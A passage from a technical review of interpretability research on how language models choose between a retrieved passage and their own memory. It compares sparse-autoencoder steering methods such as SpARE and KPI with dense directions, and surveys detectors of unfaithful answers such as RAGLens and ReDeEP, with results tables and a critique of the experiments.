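Comparing the second and fourth rows is the fairest test of the SAE itself, because both methods use differences between averages. Splitting the activations into features improved results by 4.9 points in Llama and worsened them by 1.9 in Gemma.

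AxBench can't show whether SpARE's advantage over dense vectors is real, because it tests steering toward concepts, not the choice between context and memory. Testing that advantage requires comparing SpARE with a well-tuned dense direction on the same conflicts. In October 2026, Lou and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on four instruction-tuned models. To build the dense direction, they averaged the last-token activations for questions without a passage and subtracted the average for the same questions with a contradicting passage. They edited only the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and chose the steering strength on separate validation questions.

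Each cell gives the percentage of answers from the desired source, for SpARE first and the dense direction second:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, towards memory | 58.7 / 56.8 | 49.2 / 54.6 | 77.3 / 80.9 | 55.4 / 59.0 |
| Macnoise, towards memory | 59.5 / 57.5 | 52.3 / 54.5 | 72.3 / 76.9 | 57.6 / 61.6 |
| NQ-Swap, towards context | 52.7 / 55.5 | 54.4 / 56.0 | 68.3 / 65.4 | 55.9 / 60.2 |
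| Macnoise, towards context | 30.9 / 32.8 | 34.3 / 35.1 | 42.4 / 40.6 | 29.2 / 31.1 |

The dense direction did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons and scored 1.8 points higher on average across all 16. This is strong evidence that source choice doesn't require sparse features. The evidence that dense directions are better is weak, because the results of control directions, which Lou and colleagues built from randomly grouped prompts, had standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.1 points. In the same tests, SpARE beat Minder and colleagues' learned direction in 14 of 16 comparisons. How researchers build a direction therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether it is sparse.

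The dense direction may not be specific to conflicts, since its two sets of prompts also differ in whether there is a passage at all. When Lou and colleagues used passages that agreed with the model's memory, or irrelevant ones, they got similar directions, with cosines of 0.875 to 0.899, but these steered less effectively. The direction from NQ-Swap also raised Llama's memory answers on Macnoise, from 46.2% to 60.0%. On CounterFact, another set of altered facts, it raised them only from 35.7% to 38.9%.

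A stricter comparison would give both methods the same example prompts, layers and amount of tuning. It would also measure side effects, since the main argument for sparse features is that dense edits disturb unrelated behaviour. On questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without a conflicting passage, Lou and colleagues' edits reduced accuracy from 100% to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset and direction. Zhang and colleagues found that SpARE also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, but they used a different model and test, so the two results don't show which method does less damage.

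## December 2025 to July 2026: detecting and correcting unfaithful answers

Most of the experiments so far read features at the end of the prompt, to predict or change which source the answer would follow. In December 2025, researchers also began to use SAE features to judge answers that a model had already written. Such a judgement is about whether the passage supports the answer, and an answer can fail that test without any conflict between the passage and the model's memory:

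| Passage | Answer | Conflict with memory? | Faithful? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US declared war on Taiwan | Taiwan | yes | yes | no |
| The US declared war on Taiwan | Germany | yes | no | yes |
| The US declared war on Germany (no date) | Germany, in 1917 | no | no | yes |
| The US declared war on Germany (no date) | Germany, in 1915 | no | no | no |

A perfect detector of unfaithful answers would flag the true answer "Germany, in 1917" and accept the false answer "Taiwan". Papers on the subject usually call unfaithful answers "hallucinations", a word that often means false statements elsewhere.

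### ReDeEP's two scores

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) had already distinguished unfaithful answers from knowledge conflicts, because a conflict doesn't always lead to an unfaithful answer. They studied answers to prompts that contained accurate, relevant passages. Their detector, which doesn't use an SAE, computes two scores for each token of the answer and averages them over the answer.

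The *external context score* measures how closely the answer matches the passage tokens that an attention head weights most. For each head, the detector averages the final-layer vectors of the 10% of passage tokens with the highest attention weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector of the current answer token.

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction, since earlier research had linked these blocks to stored facts. The detector converts the residual stream into word probabilities before and after the block. It then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if the block leaves the probabilities unchanged.

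In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average context score on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones. The late feed-forward blocks had higher knowledge scores on unfaithful answers. ReDeEP combines the two kinds of score by regression.

The knowledge score is a rough proxy for recall. If a block changes the probabilities of "Germany" and "Taiwan" from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the score is about 0.15 bits. The score would be the same if the block raised "Taiwan" to 90% and lowered "Germany" to 10%.

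### How RAGLens judges an answer

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced these two scores with SAE features. Their detector, RAGLens, learns from answers that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful:

1. A model processes the question, the passages and the finished answer, and an SAE encodes one layer's activations at every token of the answer.
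2. For each feature, RAGLens keeps only the highest activation anywhere in the answer.
3. It ranks the features by their mutual information with the label and keeps the top 1,000.
4. An additive model turns these 1,000 numbers into the probability that the answer is unfaithful.

SpARE also ranks features by mutual information, but measures it against a different label, the source of the answer, so a feature could score well on one label and badly on the other.

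Taking the maximum helps because an unfaithful answer may contain just one invented detail. If a feature has an activation of 8 on one token of a 200-token answer and zero on the rest, its average is 0.04. Using only the last token would miss the activation. For Llama 2 7B, doing so lowered AUROC from 0.88 to 0.81 on question answering and from 0.82 to 0.75 on summaries.

Xiong and colleagues also derive an approximation for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on each token with probability $p_1$ in unfaithful answers and $p_0$ in faithful ones, independently of the other tokens. If answers have $T$ tokens and a share $\pi$ of them are unfaithful, the maximum $\bar z$ and the label $\ell$ have mutual information of about

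$$I(\bar z;\ell) \approx \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{T\,(p_1-p_0)^2}{(p_1+p_0)/2}$$

For example, with 100 tokens, equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful answers, and probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, this gives 0.012 bits. A single such feature is nearly useless, so the detector combines many.

The derivation treats all answers as equally long, but a feature is more likely to be active somewhere in a longer answer. For example, a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, regardless of the text, has a 5% chance of being active at least once in a 50-token answer and a 39% chance in a 500-token answer. Longer answers also give the model more opportunities to make an unsupported claim. Some features may therefore predict unfaithfulness partly by tracking length, and the paper reports no control for this.

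The additive model works on the log-odds that the answer is unfaithful:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{unfaithful})}{1-P(\text{unfaithful})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(\bar z_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that the model learns for one feature. Suppose $\beta_0$ is −0.5, a feature for unsupported numbers adds 1.7, and a feature for text copied from the passage subtracts 0.4. The total of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 69%. A user can see which features raised the total and look up the tokens where they were active. In the team's tests, this model also did better than a neural network and another method that can represent interactions between features.

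### Accuracy and transfer

The main test set was RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from several models with human labels. It covers question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data, such as a restaurant's opening hours. Another, Dolly, pairs each request with an accurate document. These are the AUROC scores for detecting unfaithful answers by two Llama 2 models:

| | RAGLens | ReDeEP | Best other baseline |
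|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.841 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 0.876 | 0.795 | 0.683 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.850 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.721 |

RAGLens led in all four comparisons, though only narrowly on Dolly with the larger model. RAGTruth's labels limit how precisely it can rank detectors. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the dataset leaves many unfaithful stretches of text unlabeled, so a detector that correctly flags them loses points.

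RAGLens can also judge answers that a different model wrote, since it only needs to run its own model on the text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) takes a similar approach and reports an AUROC of 0.840 on Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers using Gemma 2 9B's activations. RAGLens achieved practically the same result with Llama's own activations. Much of the signal therefore probably comes from comparing the answer with the passage, which a model that didn't write the answer can also do, rather than from traces of how the answer was generated.

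To test transfer, Xiong and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and applied them to others. AggreFact and TofuEval both contain summaries. The first row shows how well Llama 2 7B did when the team simply asked it to reason about whether each answer was faithful:

| Training data | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, model asked directly | 0.484 | 0.574 | 0.556 |
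| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth performed almost as well on the other datasets, while the one trained on AggreFact was close to chance on RAGTruth. The team attributes this to RAGTruth's mixture of tasks, but that can't fully explain it, because a detector trained on TofuEval, which has a single task, still transferred fairly well to RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on question answering but only 0.644 on descriptions of structured data. Different kinds of unfaithful answer seem to share only some features.

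### Features for unsupported details

In Llama 3.1 8B, the team used an SAE for layer 19. Feature 22790 raises the detector's predicted probability that the answer is unfaithful. It is active when the model is about to give a number or date that the passage doesn't support, such as on words in "at the age of 34" when the passage never mentions an age. Feature 17721 lowers the predicted probability and is active on prominent words that match the passage, such as "arrested" in "could be arrested on the spot".

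GPT-5 wrote these descriptions after seeing 24 examples for each feature. To check the description of feature 22790, the team asked GPT-5 to use it to predict the feature's activation on 24 new examples. The predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual activations.

A description like "unsupported numbers" could still fit a feature that responds to numbers in general. For another feature, 37877, the team tested this by keeping the answer fixed and editing the passage:

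| Unsupported detail in the answer | Edit to the passage | Activation on the detail |
|---|---|---|
| a medal's renewal dates from January 1, 2021 (passage gives no year) | add the year 2023 | stays high |
| | add the year 2021 | falls |
| a restaurant closes at 4:00 PM on Saturday (data give 15:30) | change only the opening time | stays high |
| | change the closing time to 16:00 | falls |
| candy reaches the "soft ball" stage at 245–250°F (passage gives this for the "firm ball" stage) | assign that temperature to the soft ball stage | falls |
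| | remove the passages | falls |

In the edits that supplied matching evidence, the feature became less active although the answer's wording hadn't changed, so it responds to the relation between answer and passage, at least in these cases. An answer with no passage also lacks support, so the last edit suggests that the feature may need a passage that the answer goes beyond or contradicts. The team takes this as evidence that the feature is specific to answers based on passages. But the tests cover three hand-picked examples of one feature, and none of them checked what the model remembers, so they can't show whether an invented number came from memory.

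This design would also suit the 2024 conflict probes, because it lets researchers compare edited passages that match the answer with edited passages that don't.

### A warning sign that isn't a cause

Xiong and colleagues then changed the value of feature 22790 just before an unsupported detail:

| Value of the feature | After "at the age of" | After "scheduled to be released in" |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 30 | 2016 |
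| 0 | 25 | the future |
| 20 | an unspecified age | an unspecified time frame |

The feature normally accompanies unfaithful answers, yet amplifying it made the model stop inventing details. The examples fit the paper's suggestion that the feature reflects the model's awareness of a possible error. They fit less well with the claim in Xiong and colleagues' conference slides that such features help cause unfaithful answers. If the paper's suggestion is right, the feature is a useful warning sign, and switching it off to prevent errors would produce more of them. The paper gives only a few outputs, with no success rates and no random features for comparison, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

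Some features also activate too late to prevent an error. Feature 71784 in Llama 2 13B is associated with invented opening hours and ratings, but it typically activates only after the model has started writing them.

### Does the detector need sparsity?

With Llama 3.2 1B, the team compared detectors that used the SAE's values from before and after the activation function, which sets most of them to zero. They did the same with a transcoder, a similar network that learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful answers:

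| | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, before | 78.1% | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| SAE, after | 76.1% | 69.4% | 56.4% |
| Transcoder, before | 77.8% | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Transcoder, after | 75.9% | 73.7% | 62.0% |

The values from before the activation function did better in all six comparisons. This SAE uses TopK, which keeps only the 32 largest values at each token and discards the rest, including those that just miss the cutoff. A detector may be able to use these near misses.

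Before the activation function, each value is a weighted sum of the SAE's inputs plus an offset. A detector that uses these values relies on directions that the SAE learned under a sparsity constraint, but not on sparse activations. The result therefore doesn't show that SAE training was pointless, but it weakens the argument for taking the maximum, which assumes that features are inactive on most tokens.

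The team also tested the detector without the SAE, applying the same selection method and additive model to the raw activations of Llama 2 7B. This version did about as well as the one with SAE features when it used many inputs, but it fell behind with few, especially on AggreFact and TofuEval. The SAE helps here by concentrating the signal in a few features that a person can inspect. RAGLens's lead over ReDeEP may be due more to its labelled examples and flexible classifier than to the SAE.

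Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar pattern in text classification research. SAE features pooled over many tokens seemed to have an advantage, but it shrank when researchers compared them with dense activations that also combined information from many tokens. Another alternative is to train the detector and the model together, as *RAGognizer* (2026) does. It reports that this detects unfaithful tokens more robustly than probes fitted to a finished model.

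### Revising the answer

RAGLens doesn't steer the model. To correct answers, Xiong and colleagues sent 450 of Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth answers back to the model with a request to revise them. One version of the request said only that the answer contained hallucinations, and the other also listed the suspicious words. Three language models then judged all the answers, and two people judged 45 of them:

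| Share judged unfaithful | Original | After a general warning | After a list of suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

All the judges' ratings showed an improvement, but the fall from 71.1% to 55.6% is a difference of only seven answers (32 to 25). The drops were 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points in the language models' ratings, which covered ten times as many answers. In the human sample, listing the words beat a general warning by three answers. The team didn't try listing random words, so the gain may come partly from asking for a more careful revision.

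### Lat-Defuse: edits aimed at a known answer

In July 2026, Giannetti and colleagues returned to editing features with a method called Lat-Defuse. It addresses distraction, in which a model uses a misleading passage even though the prompt also contains the right one. Because the wrong answer may come from the context, steering the model towards its context in general wouldn't necessarily help.

Giannetti and colleagues studied models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, they selected about 255 questions on which distracting passages had misled it. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. The correct passage appeared between two distractors that were hard to tell apart from it.

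Lat-Defuse finds the first token at which the model's answer departs from the correct one. If the correct answer is "Mary Quant" and the model writes "Mary Shelley", the departure is at the second word. Lat-Defuse then searches for a change to the SAE's activations that makes the correct token more likely, while keeping the weights of the model and the SAE fixed. Giannetti and colleagues call this constrained counterfactual optimisation, a search for a limited change that would have led to a different outcome. The method recovered the correct answer in up to 94% of cases, and the successful edits were sparse.

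SpARE computes its targets from earlier prompts and applies them to new ones. Lat-Defuse runs a new search for each error and needs the correct answer, which someone using the model wouldn't have. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore read the result as evidence that a repair exists, not that a system could find and correct errors by itself. The decoding methods in the comparison also had privileged information, though it identified the correct passage rather than the correct token.

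Giannetti and colleagues conclude that interference from distractors is localised. Their success rate is weak evidence for this, because a search over thousands of features might be able to make a model produce almost any token. They could test this possibility by searching for edits that produce an arbitrary wrong answer. If those edits needed many more features or failed more often, the sparse repairs would be evidence about distraction in particular.

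### ProbeRAG: looking for conflicts without an SAE

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, which appeared at the same conference, introduces ProbeRAG, a method that combines a conflict probe with fine-tuning. Before the model answers, GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and a separate text-comparison model keeps those most similar to the question. The language model then processes each remaining statement, and the probe, a small neural network, uses the model's hidden state to predict whether the statement conflicts with the model's memory.

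ProbeRAG places special markers around the conflicting statements. During fine-tuning, an extra loss rewards the model for attending to them:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-a_{ij})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual prediction error, $a_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $P$ contains the pairs in which $j$ belongs to a marked statement. If the average attention in these pairs rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the extra loss falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Accuracy peaked when $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.3 and declined at higher values, although attention to the marked statements kept rising.

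The researchers trained the probe on MQuAKE, a dataset of original and altered facts. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe was 97% accurate on MQuAKE and 82% to 88% accurate on three question-answering datasets it wasn't trained on. The probe therefore transfers between datasets, though it may still be detecting implausible statements.

These are the exact-match scores for the same model, where a correct answer is one that follows the passage. CANOE is a baseline that fine-tunes the model with reinforcement learning:

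| | ConFiQA, one-step questions | FaithEval | SQuAD with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 49.0 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 38.1 | 42.7 | 41.8 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 86.4 | 47.6 | 44.1 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |

On ConFiQA, most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the probe. The trained baselines learned from other ConFiQA questions, and if ProbeRAG did too, ordinary fine-tuning could explain much of its score there. The probe mattered more on FaithEval and SQuAD, where ProbeRAG without it did worse than the unmodified model. The probe also helped in a further test on one dataset, where the model's F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) was 74.4 with the standard probe, 61.7 with no probe, and 60.3 with a random probe that marked statements by chance.

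AdaCAD outscored ProbeRAG for Qwen3-8B on SQuAD, 67.4 to 55.7, although the paper describes ProbeRAG as the best method on every dataset and model. ProbeRAG directs attention to a conflicting statement whether or not the statement is true. ConFiQA's passages contain deliberately altered facts, so many of the answers counted in the 91.7% are faithful to the passage but false.

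## September 2026: selecting features by their effect on one another

SpARE ranks features by how well each one predicts the model's answer, but it doesn't check what each one does when amplified. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented Key Path Identification (KPI). KPI starts from SpARE's ranking, steers with each of the top features in turn, and keeps those that many of the others activate. It edits 8 to 15 features per model, fewer than SpARE edits in any one layer of Gemma 2 9B.

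### A single feature against the whole set

The idea came from a test on Gemma 2 9B. The team steered with each context feature alone on 200 questions and counted how many unfaithful answers it corrected. In layers 30 and 31, most features corrected few answers, but some corrected more than SpARE's whole set for the same layer. In layer 30, the most effective feature ranked below several weak ones on mutual information, so SpARE can't include it without selecting them too.

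The comparison may not be entirely even. The team steered Gemma with single features at twice their largest recorded activation, whereas SpARE's targets are average activations. If a feature's largest activation is 60 and its average is 5, single-feature steering adds 120 times the feature's decoder vector, while SpARE at a strength of 3 adds at most 15 times that vector. The paper also describes the baseline both as SpARE and as steering with all the context features. If the baseline only added context features, it was the version of SpARE that did worse than no steering in Zhao and colleagues' ablation.

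Other work also suggests that large sets include features that don't help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* varied the number of features from 100 to 1,500 on three tasks, including knowledge conflicts. Success rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a model keep bringing up the tower, reports that steering with several tower features was only marginally better than steering with one well-chosen feature.

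However, a smaller set is not automatically a better one. The neighbour-selection study keeps a core of top-ranked features and adds the candidates whose decoder vectors are most similar to them, with less weight for less similar ones. It compared several sets on making Gemma 2 2B's output less toxic, starting from SpARE's ranking:

| Features used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SpARE's usual number | 70.4% |
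| ten times as many | 69.1% |
| the core alone | 68.6% |
| the core and its neighbours | 71.6% |

Cutting the feature set to its core made steering worse, but adding neighbouring features more than reversed the loss. On knowledge conflicts, this addition improved SpARE by 0.3 points in Gemma 2 2B and about 1.6 points in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Some features that look redundant therefore seem to help a little.

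### Building the graph

KPI has six steps:

1. Rank the features in a range of layers by mutual information, and keep the ten highest-ranked context features in each layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the range is layers 18 to 36, which gives 190 candidates.
2. Steer with each candidate separately on ten prompts. In the edited layer and every later layer of the range, record the five features whose average activation rises most.
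3. Draw a link from the steered feature to each recorded feature that is also a candidate.
4. Rank all the candidates by their number of incoming links.
5. Test the top-ranked features one at a time on 200 questions. The layer that contains the most effective one becomes the key layer.
6. Steer with the top-ranked features from the key layer and earlier layers, all at once.

For a steered feature $u$ and another feature $v$, the average rise over the set of prompts $D$ is

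$$\bar{\Delta}_{u\to v} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left(a_v^{(u)}(x) - a_v(x)\right)$$

where $a_v(x)$ is the normal activation of $v$ on prompt $x$ and $a_v^{(u)}(x)$ is its activation while the team steers with $u$.

For example, suppose there are three layers with two candidates each, and KPI records only the one other feature that rises most in each layer. "None" means that the feature that rises most wasn't a candidate.

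| Steered feature | Link in layer 1 | Link in layer 2 | Link in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 1) | B | C | E |
| B (layer 1) | none | C | E |
| C (layer 2) | | none | E |
| D (layer 2) | | C | F |
| E (layer 3) | | | none |
| F (layer 3) | | | E |

E has four incoming links, C has three, B and F have one each, and A and D have none. Suppose KPI tests the four linked features and finds that C corrects the most answers. Layer 2 is then the key layer, and KPI steers with B and C. It drops E, despite its four links, because the edit to C will already affect the later layer that contains E.

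Zhang and colleagues reason that a feature with many incoming links is a bottleneck where the effects of many other features come together. But the number of incoming links also depends on the layer. In Gemma, a candidate in layer 18 can receive links from only 9 others, while one in layer 28 can receive them from 109 and one in layer 36 from 189. Choosing a key layer removes the features after it, but among the rest, those in later layers can still receive more links. All the features KPI selected for Gemma are in layers 23 to 28.

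Building Gemma's graph took 3.9 hours on one A100 processor. Ten prompts were nearly enough, since the top 15 features they produced overlapped with those from 200 prompts by 73% in Gemma and 87% in Llama 3 8B. The number of candidates mattered more in Llama, where KPI corrected 114 of 200 answers with five candidates per layer, 141 with ten and 132 with thirty. The method needs SAEs for consecutive layers, and the team found no satisfactory ones for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

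### Accuracy on ignored passages

The main test used 200 questions for each model and dataset, separate from those used to select features. The model had ignored the altered passage on all of these questions. The judge model was instructed to reject only answers very different from the reference. STA, another baseline, selects features whose activation differs in both strength and frequency between the two groups of answers.

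| Accuracy (%) | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Worked examples | 22.8 | 16.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| CAD | 8.2 | 14.7 | 11.5 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 17.0 |
| STA | 61.2 | 24.0 | 31.7 | 47.2 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| SpARE | 68.8 | 48.8 | 69.5 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
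| KPI | 72.8 | 50.7 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 58.5 | 75.8 |

KPI scored highest in every column. The paper reports an average improvement of 18% over the best baseline, in relative terms. SpARE averages 56.7% over the six columns and KPI averages 66.8%, a difference of about 10 percentage points. A large part of this difference comes from Gemma on Macnoise. Without that column, the averages are 59.4% and 65.0%, a relative improvement of about 9%. For Llama 3 on NQ-Swap and Llama 3.1 on Macnoise, KPI's lead is smaller than one standard deviation of its score.

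SpARE may score low for Gemma on Macnoise because the team ran it on the six layers from the original paper, 23 to 25 and 29 to 31, which leave out KPI's key layer, 28. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the low score to the choice of layers, arguing that steering with a large set of them makes it hard to see which ones matter. Running SpARE on layers 23 to 28 would show how much of the 33-point gap comes from the layers and how much from the features.

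The test contains only questions on which the model ignored the passage, so the milder baselines unsurprisingly did badly. Zhao and colleagues' test also included questions on which the model already followed the passage, and there worked examples came second throughout NQ-Swap. The new test also covers only steering towards the passage. SpARE can steer towards memory as well, but Zhang and colleagues report no version of KPI that does.

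The comparison also doesn't show that the links are the reason KPI does better. KPI tests how well features steer before it chooses a key layer, whereas SpARE never tests its features individually. A simpler method could take the same candidates, test each one, and combine the most effective 8 to 15 without drawing a graph. If that worked as well, the links would be unnecessary. The paper's ablation doesn't test this alternative. It shows that on Macnoise, Gemma's eight selected features worked better together than any one of them alone, so they do add to each other's effect.

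The lists of selected features give some evidence that they aren't just responding to quirks of one dataset. Zhang and colleagues ran the selection separately on NQ-Swap and Macnoise:

| Model | Key layer on both datasets | Selected on Macnoise | Selected on NQ-Swap | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

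NQ-Swap's mismatched names and Macnoise's machine-written style are different flaws, so a feature on both lists is less likely to depend on either. The evidence is weakest for Llama 3.1, whose features also steered less effectively on NQ-Swap than on Macnoise. The team attributes this difference to SAE quality, but it used the same SAEs on both datasets, so their quality alone can't explain it.

### Adding features without removing any

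KPI succeeds by only adding features, although SpARE without its removal step did worse than no steering in Zhao and colleagues' ablation. Zhang and colleagues tried removal in early experiments and found it less effective and harder to control. They infer that KPI's gain comes from better feature selection.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. The model's accuracy on KPI's questions was close to zero before any edit, so no edit could noticeably lower it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, over 40% of answers already followed the passage, and an edit that damaged the model would reduce that share. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because KPI corrected most of the answers and did little damage on prompts without a conflict.

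SpARE and KPI also add different amounts. SpARE raises each feature towards its average, multiplied by the strength. KPI adds a multiple of the feature's largest activation regardless of its current value, which for one of Gemma's layer 28 features means adding 80 times the decoder vector. SpARE's larger set might also contain many features that push the residual stream in some irrelevant direction, making the removals necessary to cancel that push. Adding SpARE's full set at several strengths, on the same questions and with no removals, would distinguish between these possibilities.

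### Side effects and transfer

A method that makes a model follow its passage should not change its other answers. Zhang and colleagues checked this on prompts whose passage agreed with the model's memory, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge). The columns show which dataset supplied the features.

| Accuracy (%) | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
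|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict, no steering | 99.8 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| No conflict, SpARE | 88.2 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| No conflict, KPI | 95.0 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 95.5 |
| GSM8K, no steering | 38.2 | 40.9 | 62.6 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 62.6 |
| GSM8K, SpARE | 32.0 | 36.7 | 55.4 | 33.1 | 37.8 | 53.0 |
| GSM8K, KPI | 33.0 | 38.8 | 61.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

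On prompts without a conflict, KPI lowered scores by 0.8 to 4.8 points and SpARE by 4.2 to 23.2. The passage supports the right answer on these prompts, so SpARE's errors can't come from following it too closely, and they suggest more general damage. SpARE did the least damage in Gemma with features from Macnoise, which was also the combination that worked worst on conflicts. The edit may have had little effect there.

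Both methods made the models worse at mathematics, although they edited only the last token of the prompt. KPI lowered scores by 1.1 to 5.2 points and SpARE by 3.2 to 9.6. The drops were almost equal for Llama 3.1 with Macnoise features. Neither method changed MMLU scores by more than 0.7 points.

The difference on MMLU grew much larger when the team applied the edits to every token. SpARE's scores fell to between 23.0% and 30.1%, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. KPI's scores were between 60.1% and 67.1%, compared with 64.1% to 69.6% without steering. SpARE's designers edited only the last token, so this is a severe test of their method, but the result matters for anyone who wants an edit to last through a long answer.

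To test transfer, the team applied the same features and strengths to the counterfactual part of FaithEval, where the entire passage supports an invented answer, rather than just having one name swapped. They used the whole dataset, including questions on which the model already followed the passage.

| Model | Source of the features | No steering | SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap | 51.7% | 22.4% | 58.1% |
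| Llama 3 8B | Macnoise | 51.7% | 20.0% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Swap | 48.0% | 13.1% | 60.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Macnoise | 48.0% | 11.1% | 60.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | NQ-Swap | 52.0% | 50.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise | 52.0% | 60.4% | 61.4% |

KPI improved on the unsteered model by 6.4 to 12.9 points. SpARE scored below the unsteered model in five of the six cases, and far below it with both Llama models. These scores don't show whether the Llama models went back to their memory answers or stopped giving sensible answers. SpARE's one improvement again came from Gemma with Macnoise features.

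This is stronger evidence for KPI than the main test, because FaithEval can show losses as well as gains and was not used to choose the features. The passages are still artificial.

### How the selected features act

Feature 84485 in layer 28 comes first on both of Gemma's lists. To see how such features work, Zhang and colleagues steered with single features and measured the change in attention to the words in the passage that give its answer. They compared several kinds of feature:

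| Feature | Layer measured | Effect on attention to the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| key feature, layer 28 | next key layer | rises in most heads |
| another strong feature, layer 24 | next layer | many more falls |
| the same feature, layer 24 | next key layer | rises in most heads |
| 14451, layer 28, high mutual information but weak steering | 29 | smaller rises, more falls |

The team concludes that the layer 24 feature has little direct effect on attention and works by activating stronger features in later layers. This agrees with Xin and colleagues' finding that context features increase attention to the document in retrieval heads. As in that study, the change in attention may be a side effect.

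The team then compared decoder vectors to find the feature in each other layer most similar to layer 28's key feature, and steered with each one. Features in neighbouring layers were often very similar and steered well, but both similarity and effect declined with distance from layer 28. Adding the key feature's own decoder vector in earlier layers worked about as well as adding it in layer 28. The team estimates that the pattern forms and acts mainly in layers 26 to 29.

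Some of the selected features may therefore be near-copies of one direction that different SAEs each learned. Adding the direction early works because the residual stream carries it to later layers. A single vector working in several layers also fits Minder and colleagues' proposal that source choice depends on one direction, although the paper doesn't compare feature 84485 with their direction for Gemma.

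The same result raises a problem for the graph, whose links are supposed to show that one feature activates another. An edit can raise a similar feature's activation without the model computing anything. Suppose the steered feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and another feature's encoder responds to the direction (0.8, 0.6). Adding 10 units of the first raises the second's input by 8. Every link within the edited layer must arise this way, because no block runs between the edit and the measurement. In later layers, the added vector is still in the residual stream and can have the same effect.

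A feature may then have a high link count only because it resembles many of the other candidates. Subtracting the rise that this overlap predicts would leave the part due to the model's own computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more distant, less similar features do affect one another through such computation, and those links would remain after the subtraction.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* introduced the *attribution graph*, an established way to study how features affect each other. It shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to a particular output token. To build one, researchers replace the model's feed-forward blocks with transcoders. In the standard version, they also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values on that prompt, so that contributions add up. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 and a connection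 of 0.5 to the output adds 2.5 to the output's score.

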